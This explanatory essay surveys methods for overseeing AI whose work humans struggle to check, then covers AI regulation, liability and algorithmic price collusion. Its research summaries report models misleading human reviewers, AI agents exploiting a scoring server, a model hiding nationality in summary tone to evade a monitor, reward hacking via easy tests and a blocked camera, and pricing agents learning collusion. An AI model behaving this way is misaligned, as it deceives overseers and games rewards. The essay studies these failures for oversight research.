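Anthropic could rewrite a 17-million-line proof safely because a program checked every change. Much other work has no such verifier, so a person has to judge the treatment plan, legal opinion or company strategy, and may misjudge work that is better than their own.

Suppose a system produces 100 plans, of which 90 are good. A reviewer approves 80 per cent of the good plans and rejects 60 per cent of the bad ones, so 18 of the 24 rejections, or 75 per cent, are mistakes. If the system improves until 99 plans in 100 are good and the reviewer's accuracy stays the same, about 97 per cent of the rejections are mistakes. The reviewer then has good reason to approve everything, which would let the bad plan through.

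The same errors affect training when reviewers' ratings are the reward, because a system can learn to repeat faults they don't notice.

### How reviewers go wrong

People who receive automated advice often stop checking for themselves. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight, and gave some of the students a computer that announced most of the important events. Students with the computer responded to 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97 per cent of the same events.

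Experience helps people catch a system's errors, but even experts miss many of them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. Other experiments have found the opposite mistake, in which people quickly abandon a good algorithm after seeing it fail.

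Training on human approval can make these errors more common. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models this way and gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The models became no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

### Thirty mathematicians and 39 proofs

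Experts with more time do better, but it takes them a lot of effort. In the First Proof project, mathematicians use research problems they have solved but not published to test AI systems. The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading scheme, and some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI, after consulting experts, thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians had already found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

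In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions from four systems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution could pass despite an error if a specialist could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. By this standard, 17 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems.

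Most of the reviewing took place at a two-day meeting, which works out at about a day and a half of expert time per solution. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones. One solution cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. Another claimed that a result held everywhere, although its source showed only that it held "almost everywhere", a weaker condition that allows exceptions. This hid the main difficulty of the problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have struggled to pinpoint the error. All three referees recommended rejection.

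Correct proofs could be hard to check too. One referee called a proof essentially flawless but found its technical arguments so interleaved that checking them line by line was quite difficult. In another case, referees spent a lot of time on a claim that a solution had wrongly attributed to the literature. They decided the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

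Researchers who reuse such grades have to decide what to do about disagreements. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automatic graders from the referees' reports and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. In its own expert study, *RMA* (2026) recorded a verdict on a first-batch solution as inconclusive unless all the experts agreed. Leaving out disputed cases gives a cleaner answer key, but it also removes the proofs that people found hardest to judge, where an automatic grader would be most useful.

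The third batch, in October, discouraged systems from wasting referees' time. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), solutions scored between −1 and 1 for correctness, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A blank answer scored 0. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting an answer raises a system's score on average only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right.

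First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Yet a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. The referees also worked in unusually good conditions, because every problem had a known proof of at most 12 pages and the organisers had looked for specialists in each subject. A company that asks a model for advice every day has no known answer to compare it with and no such specialists to check it.

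### Splitting the task

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. In task decomposition, people or models split a task until each part is small enough to check, then combine the results and check each combination.

In 2021 Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train a model to summarise novels. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. A reviewer could check each summary against the text it was made from without reading the whole novel. People who had read the books gave about 15 per cent of the final summaries a score of 5 out of 7 and about 5 per cent a 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people. Many summaries read like lists of events because the model had lost the connections between distant passages.

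Small errors also add up. If each of a task's 100 parts independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37 per cent. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, by splitting it into single moves and having language models vote on each one. With 20 discs, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. But the puzzle has a known method that divides neatly into moves, unlike most work that needs a human judge.

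The main objection to decomposition is that a fault can lie in how the parts fit together. Ten departments may each submit a sensible plan that relies on the same spare engineer, and a reviewer who reads one plan at a time will approve all ten. Reviewers can also check the plans against each other, but while ten plans form a manageable 45 pairs, 100 plans form 4,950, and some conflicts appear only when three or more plans are combined. Decomposition is therefore most useful when people already know how the parts depend on one another. In a proof, for example, listing every step separately would make it easier to see that the hardest one is missing.

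### Debate

In debate, two models argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, reasoning that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it when an opponent points it out.

The best-known experiment used questions about short stories. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models read a story and argue for different answers. The judge could see only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. When weaker models judged, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent.

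These judges lacked information that the debaters could quote, but a supervisor may have all the information and still not be able to follow the reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the judge could not see the text, but on other tasks it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about Covid-19 and climate change, topics on which judges already hold beliefs. People who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate in judging the claims than people who heard only one. This is encouraging because real supervisors have prejudices too, but the study used claims that fact-checkers had already settled.

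A dishonest debater can still win by making an argument too complicated to refute. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2025 with a version of debate in which one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The second model therefore doesn't have to name the false claim. If it gives each of 100 independent claims a probability of 99 per cent, it is again unlikely that all of them are true, and the judge has a reason to doubt the conclusion. They proved that an honest debater can win without using much more computation than its opponent if the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes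 in these probabilities. Nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train the solver to write work that is easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2024 on school maths problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In its "helpful" role, the larger model had to produce correct solutions, and in its "sneaky" role, incorrect ones. The researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds and repeated the cycle.

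Over the rounds, people with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had taken part in training. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them.

Training for solutions that were easy to check produced roughly half the gain in accuracy that training for correctness alone did, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. If a model started at 50 per cent and could reach 90 per cent with correctness training, a tax of this size would leave it at 70 per cent. A hospital might accept that if its doctors could then catch most of the remaining errors, but not if they would approve the same proportion of wrong answers as before.

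*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to be correct, and a translator then rewrites its solution for the checker without changing the answer. The translation may not describe how the solver reached its answer. This is acceptable for a maths problem but would be a serious fault in an explanation of why a bank refused a loan.

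The main objection is that a solver trained to convince a verifier may learn to be persuasive instead of clear. The sneaky role addresses this by exposing the verifier to persuasive wrong answers during training. But this protects only against tricks the sneaky model finds, and the researchers need an answer key to tell which solutions are wrong.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A strong model can sometimes learn more from a weak supervisor's labels than the supervisor knows. It may already have most of the ability it needs and use the labels mainly to identify the task. Random labelling mistakes also tend to cancel out, as they do when a network imitates several experts.

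Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained model − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the trained model 72 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the share of the gap recovered is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. A model that only matched its supervisor would have a share of 0. The share does not reflect the size of the gap, so a supervisor at 79 per cent and a trained model at 79.6 per cent, with the same ceiling, also give 0.6.

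Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in 2023, using a model at about the level of GPT-2 to label examples for GPT-4. GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training method let it keep confident answers that contradicted the labels. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what supervisors need.

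Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a far higher figure from a different pair of models. A model with half a billion weights supervised one with four billion. Two researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested their own ideas, sharing results on a forum. They recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

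Their best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on new maths tasks and 0.47 on programming. The programming result was about twice that of the human-tuned method. The next-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but made programming results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests this may reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested a single idea with a simple scoring method.

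The 0.97 also depended on help that a real supervisor would not have. The agents could submit any idea to a server that scored it against known answers, so they could keep whatever worked on those models and tasks. They also tried to exploit the scoring. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without using the weak supervisor. Anthropic detected such entries and disqualified them.

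A deeper objection is that a small model may be a poor stand-in for a person. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so a very capable one might predict people's mistakes accurately and learn to repeat them. The usual reply is that researchers can look for methods on tasks with known answers and then use them where answers are unknown. This works only if the methods carry over from one kind of task to another, and the results on programming and Claude Sonnet 4 give reasons to doubt that they do.

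### Approving each step on its foreseeable merit

All four methods try to improve the supervisor's judgement or make better use of it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts what the system can learn from the results of its actions. It addresses schemes in which two or more steps together earn a high reward that none would earn alone. A reviewer might miss such a scheme even after seeing every step.

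In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action's value includes the rewards that follow it later. The system chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with a reviewer's forecast:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The reviewer judges how useful the step is likely to be before seeing where it leads. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the reviewer can foresee.

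In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the task they covered. Suppose easy and thorough tests both receive a reward of 1, and the code then receives 1 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests, which total 2, over thorough ones, which total 1.6. With MONA, both choices receive 1 at the first step, so the model gains nothing by writing easy tests.

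With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and earned a high reward, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

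In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality matched it every time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it.

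The model had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned 61,468 dollars a year and spent 61,113, the summary described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the new summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's, which was about as high as possible without the information.

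The last experiment used a simple grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, the program learned to block a camera with one of the boxes so that it could push both in and collect the reward twice. With MONA and accurate approval, it pushed in one box as intended.

These benefits depend on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as the approval score for the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

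MONA can block good plans that reviewers don't yet appreciate. Suppose reviewers give an odd move in Go an approval score of 0.1 and a standard move 0.5, even though the odd move would win more games. A system trained with MONA would learn the standard move. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. They argue that systems trained with MONA can still exceed human performance. Reviewers can indeed recognise some good steps that they would never have thought of.

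In Go, there is little reason to accept this drawback, because the rules define winning exactly. Accepting it makes more sense for a system that runs a company's finances, where a strange plan with excellent reported results may be either brilliant or fraudulent. A team could also let a system learn from outcomes in a reliable simulation, then ask reviewers to study its strangest successes before using any of them.

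MONA doesn't prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering a user or writing code that simply contains the expected answers. It also doesn't stop a model from learning to make a step sound better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues advised in January 2025 that developers of current systems should first improve their monitoring, and presented MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

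### Tests with an answer key

Almost all the experiments on these methods used tasks where the researchers already knew the right answer, or could calculate it.

| Method | Tasks in the main experiments | How researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|
| **Decomposition** | Book summaries, Towers of Hanoi | Ratings by people who had read the books, known solution |
| **Debate** | Questions about stories, factual claims | Known answers |
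| **Legibility training** | School maths | Known answers |
| **Weak-to-strong training** | Language, chess, maths and programming tasks | Known answers or recorded human choices |
| **MONA** | Short programs, artificial loans, a grid | Separate tests and rules set by the researchers |

Book summaries are the main exception, since a book has no single correct summary. Even there, the researchers could find people who understood the whole task. None of these experiments shows how well a method works when nobody can check the result, and it is hard to see how any experiment could show that directly.

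An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch faults by planting known ones in the work they check. Suppose they catch 40 of 50 planted faults and find 80 real ones. If real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, the work contained about 100 real faults and the reviewers missed about 20. If real faults are harder to spot and the reviewers catch only 40 per cent of them, there were about 200 and they missed about 120. Faults from the system's past work make better test cases than invented ones because they resemble the mistakes it makes. But they include only mistakes that somebody has already caught, so the reviewers could be missing more real faults than the test suggests.

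## Approving a system that keeps changing, and answering for it

A regulator who tests a system before it goes on sale tests only one version. Suppose a developer sells a model that detects lung tumours on scans and retrains it every quarter. After three years, hospitals are using the thirteenth version, but the regulator has tested only the first. If each version needed a six-month review, it would be two versions out of date by the time it reached patients. But if new versions needed no review, a developer could get a well-tested model approved and then replace it with a poor one.

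American medical device law has this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, so later changes generally require another application. The main solution in both the US and the EU is to assess planned changes together with the first version.

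### Change control plans for medical devices

A manufacturer uses a predetermined change control plan to set out what it intends to change in a device and how it will test each change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the agency reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

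A plan has three parts. One of them, the description of modifications, lists each change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes, so "improve the model" would not be enough.

In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and retrain, test and release the model. It must set the required test results beforehand and keep the test data separate from the training data. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

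One of the first devices with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It shows users how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. One of the studies supporting the application tested it with nurses who were not ultrasound specialists. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan.

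The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance gives hypothetical examples of changes that fall outside a plan. In one, a manufacturer has a plan to make its skin-lesion software work on more smartphones. It can add any phone whose camera meets the plan's minimum specifications, but it needs a new application for a heat-sensing camera or for a version that patients use themselves.

In another example, a manufacturer retrains intensive-care software that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A plan can therefore cover improvements to what a model already does, but not new abilities it happens to acquire.

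A manufacturer that makes a significant change to its device without following its protocol will probably need a new application. Selling the changed device without one can lead to seizure or a court order.

Most manufacturers of AI devices don't use these plans, according to research covering 2023 to 2025 reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers call this a missed opportunity. The low use may partly reflect how rarely some manufacturers update their models, since a plan is worth the effort only if the manufacturer knows what it will want to change.

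### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

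A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after going on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

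A model that developers retrain every quarter may not "continue to learn" in this sense. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but each quarterly version stays fixed. The general definition should still lead to the same result, because it covers only changes that were not foreseen or planned in the first assessment.

It is still unclear which changes count as a substantial modification. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a group of companies complains that the definition is vague. For general-purpose models, the Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed by comparing its abilities and individual answers before and after the change, or by using facts about the change as a proxy.

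The FDA reviews an American manufacturer's plan, and an outside body normally assesses a medical device in the EU. But the provider of a credit-scoring system can usually carry out the AI Act assessment itself, so it both sets the limits on future changes and decides whether they are good enough.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of systems that continue to learn have to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. Suppose the tumour model misses 8 tumours in 100, and doctors who rely on it overlook 4 of those 8. If the developer uses the doctors' reports as labels, the next version will learn that those 4 scans are healthy. To avoid this, the developer could use later diagnoses, or have some doctors read a sample of scans without seeing the model's results.

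Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. They need to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to override or stop it. Making oversight possible doesn't ensure that people will notice errors. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment usually gave a wrong rating when the supposed AI rating was wrong.

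Updates make this harder because a new version can miss different tumours even when its overall score is the same. Suppose the old and new versions of the tumour model each miss 8 tumours in 100, but only 3 of those misses are the same. The new version then misses 5 tumours that the old one found. A doctor who has learned where the old version fails will be looking in the wrong places, so the developer should tell users which kinds of cases the new version handles differently.

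The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a medical model in the EU still has to comply with existing medical device law.

### One model under both sets of rules

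Suppose the first version of the tumour model detects 92 per cent of tumours in adults. Under its plan, the developer may release a retrained version each quarter if false alarms fall and the detection rate is no more than 2 percentage points below the first version's, which means at least 90 per cent.

After the first retraining, the model detects 366 of the 400 tumours in the test scans, or 91.5 per cent. With so few tumours, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to 88.8 per cent, which is too low for the developer to release the new version. With 2,000 tumours and the same detection rate, the interval would extend down only to 90.3 per cent, and the developer could release it. If one scan in fifty shows a tumour, finding 2,000 of them takes about 100,000 scans. Reusing last quarter's test scans would be cheaper, but after a dozen versions have been tested on the same scans,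 a good score could partly be luck.

The plan compares every version with the first, as in the FDA's intensive-care example, so that small losses from one version to the next can't add up unnoticed.

The developer then wants to extend the model to children.

| Change | FDA | EU AI Act, once its duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrained version meets the limits** | Release it, update the labelling and keep records | No new assessment if the first one covered the change |
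| **Retrained version detects too few tumours** | The plan does not allow its release | The change is outside the limits that the first assessment covered |
| **Developer uses a different method to decide which test scans show tumours** | Probably a new application | New assessment if the change affects compliance |
| **Model extended to children** | New application | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

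The accuracy limits offer little protection to children. If the model detects 91 per cent of tumours in adults but only 70 per cent in children, and children account for 2 per cent of the tumours, the overall rate is still 90.6 per cent and the model would pass its quarterly test.

A developer might try to get around this by listing children as a planned change from the start. Recital 128 makes that difficult in the EU, because it treats a system whose intended purpose has changed as a new system. The FDA allows a plan to include retraining for a particular group within the population the device is already authorised for. If the original authorisation had covered patients of all ages, the developer could have planned to improve the model for children.

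### What a person can demand about a decision

Approval protects people in general, but someone refused a contract wants that decision explained. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved.

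The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. This resembles rerunning a model with realistic changes to the inputs, which also works for an opaque model.

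A company can't refuse someone an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to disclose the protected information to the court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

The ruling applies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company can't necessarily avoid the duty by having an employee click "approve".

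Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person uses the output of a high-risk system. Anyone significantly affected by the decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. A patient whose doctor consulted the tumour model would often have neither right, although doctors usually have a separate duty to explain a diagnosis.

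To explain a decision by a model that has since changed, a bank needs to keep the old version and the data it used. Suppose a customer asks in June why she was refused credit in February. If the bank puts her data into June's model, it may find that a lower debt ratio would have led to approval, even though February's model would still have refused her. A system that updates every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year, so it may be easier to calculate the explanation at the time of each refusal and store it.

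### The responsibility gap

An explanation may show that a model made a harmful mistake without settling who should answer for it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can answer for what some learning machines do. People can fairly hold a manufacturer or operator responsible only if that party could have predicted and controlled what the machine did. A machine that learns for itself can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle. Society is unlikely to give up such machines, so Matthias concludes that it will face harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

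The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats responsibility as a matter of degree, with people becoming less responsible as they lose the ability to control a technology or intervene in it. That view is easier to defend, because most learning systems leave their developers some control.

One reply is that people choose to use an unpredictable machine and are responsible for that choice. A hospital that knows it can't foresee what a model will learn has a reason to test the model more often or keep its parameters fixed. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide what duties go with a technology as they develop it.

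Another reply is that people can often predict how many errors a machine will make, even when they can't predict which ones. A developer whose model misses 8 per cent of tumours can expect about 800 misses among 10,000 patients with tumours, and can set aside money for compensation. This works only while the error rate stays near 8 per cent, so Matthias's argument is strongest for a system that keeps learning without limits. A change control plan weakens the argument by committing the developer to a range of performance.

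Compensation also doesn't require blame. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that this leaves a "retribution gap", because people who suffer serious harm often want someone to deserve punishment. If the developer, the hospital and the doctor all took reasonable care, there may be no such person. Many accidents that don't involve learning machines leave the same gap, so it is a weaker reason to treat these machines as a special case.

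### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has mostly focused on compensation rather than blame. Under its new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. As Inside Privacy explains, the directive extends liability to AI and other software and to more kinds of damage, including psychological harm.

A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Unpredictability alone therefore does not excuse the manufacturer, whereas Matthias holds that it removes responsibility.

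A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. For software, this defence fails if the manufacturer had control over the update that caused the defect, or over a necessary safety update whose absence caused it. If the tumour model's seventh version misses tumours that the first would have found, the developer can't rely on the first version having been safe. It may still be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can restrict this defence.

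A patient would struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque model. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes two forms of help. Patients can get access to the company's evidence, and courts can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm, which the company can try to rebut. For example, a court can presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. This gives developers a strong reason to keep old versions and test results.

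The directive does not cover purely financial loss. A patient whose cancer went undetected could claim, but a customer wrongly refused a loan would need another legal basis.

All 27 member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that go on sale after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A model that went on sale in 2025 and has changed every quarter since will be harder to classify. A substantial modification could bring it under the new rules, while ordinary retraining might not.

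Many governments were behind schedule. By June 2026, about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The same month, Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that many countries were making no progress and that significant national differences had already appeared. Drafts still have to pass through parliament, so some countries will probably miss the deadline. In those countries, an injured person would have to rely mainly on existing national law, because an EU directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies.

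### When pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Pricing algorithms are hard to deal with under any of these rules. Software that sets petrol prices is not normally high-risk under the AI Act, it makes no decision about a particular customer, and paying too much for petrol is a purely financial loss. The owner's aim of earning a profit is legal, yet two such programs may learn to keep prices high in a way that would be illegal if their owners had agreed to it.

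Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. In the basic version, two programs repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each could see both prices from the previous round, but they had no other way to communicate. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation. After every round, a program updates one entry:

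Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the pair of prices from the last round, a is the price the program just chose, and π is the profit it earned. The last term is the highest value in the table for the new situation s′. α is the learning rate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the current entry is 5.0, the profit is 0.3 and the best next entry is 5.2. The new value is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2) ≈ 5.04.

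The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. In most settings, they earned between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made compared with competing firms. High prices alone might have meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

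Such a response makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each shop earns 10 a day at the high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 13 on the first day, then only 5 a day for the next five days while the rival keeps its own price low. It earns 38 over the six days, compared with 60 if it had kept the high price. A program can learn this from its profits without any concept of an agreement.

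The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied how profit margins changed after stations adopted it. In places with two competing stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. A margin of 8 cents a litre would become about 10 cents. The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted it, which fits with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

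However, the researchers couldn't see which stations used the software or how it worked. They inferred its use from sudden shifts in pricing, such as more frequent changes and faster reactions to rivals. Economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown that prices can rise simply because one firm's software reacts faster than its rival's, which discourages the rival from cutting prices. The German results are therefore good evidence that the software raised margins, but weaker evidence that it had learned to punish price cuts.

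Critics of the simulations point out that the programs learned slowly. A typical run took about 850,000 rounds, which is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about a year and seven months at one a minute. A company could do most of the training in a simulation, but its program would then face rivals it had not trained with. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices ended up much closer to the competitive level when their programs used a learning method that also worked out what they would have earned at other prices.

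Language models weaken the objection about speed. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market, and it soon reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went. A company could therefore raise its prices by accident by giving a model an ordinary instruction to protect long-term profit.

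Competition law in the EU and the US generally prohibits companies from agreeing on prices, but allows each company to observe its rivals and respond independently. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies can't escape liability for illegal pricing by blaming an algorithm. This leaves open whether two companies have broken the law if their programs separately learned to set prices, since nobody agreed to anything.

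The newest American rules mainly deal with competitors that share a tool. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using private data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the company's use of such data. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of an illegal restraint of trade, and coercing others into following its recommendations. The law probably wouldn't cover two companies that each train their own program on public prices.

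Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has had a broader power to investigate a whole market and order changes to fix a serious and lasting problem with competition, even if no company broke the law. It could in principle use this power against high prices that separate programs had learned to maintain, without deciding who was to blame.

Economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms themselves. An authority would feed a company's program invented market data, including a sudden price cut by a rival, and check whether the program punished the cut in a way that keeps prices high. Nobody would need to understand the program's weights. But a program in a competitive market also lowers its price when a rival does, so the authority would have to test whether the program cuts its price by more than the company needs to win back customers. If the program keeps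 learning, the authority would also have to repeat the test, because a program that passes may later learn to punish price cuts.
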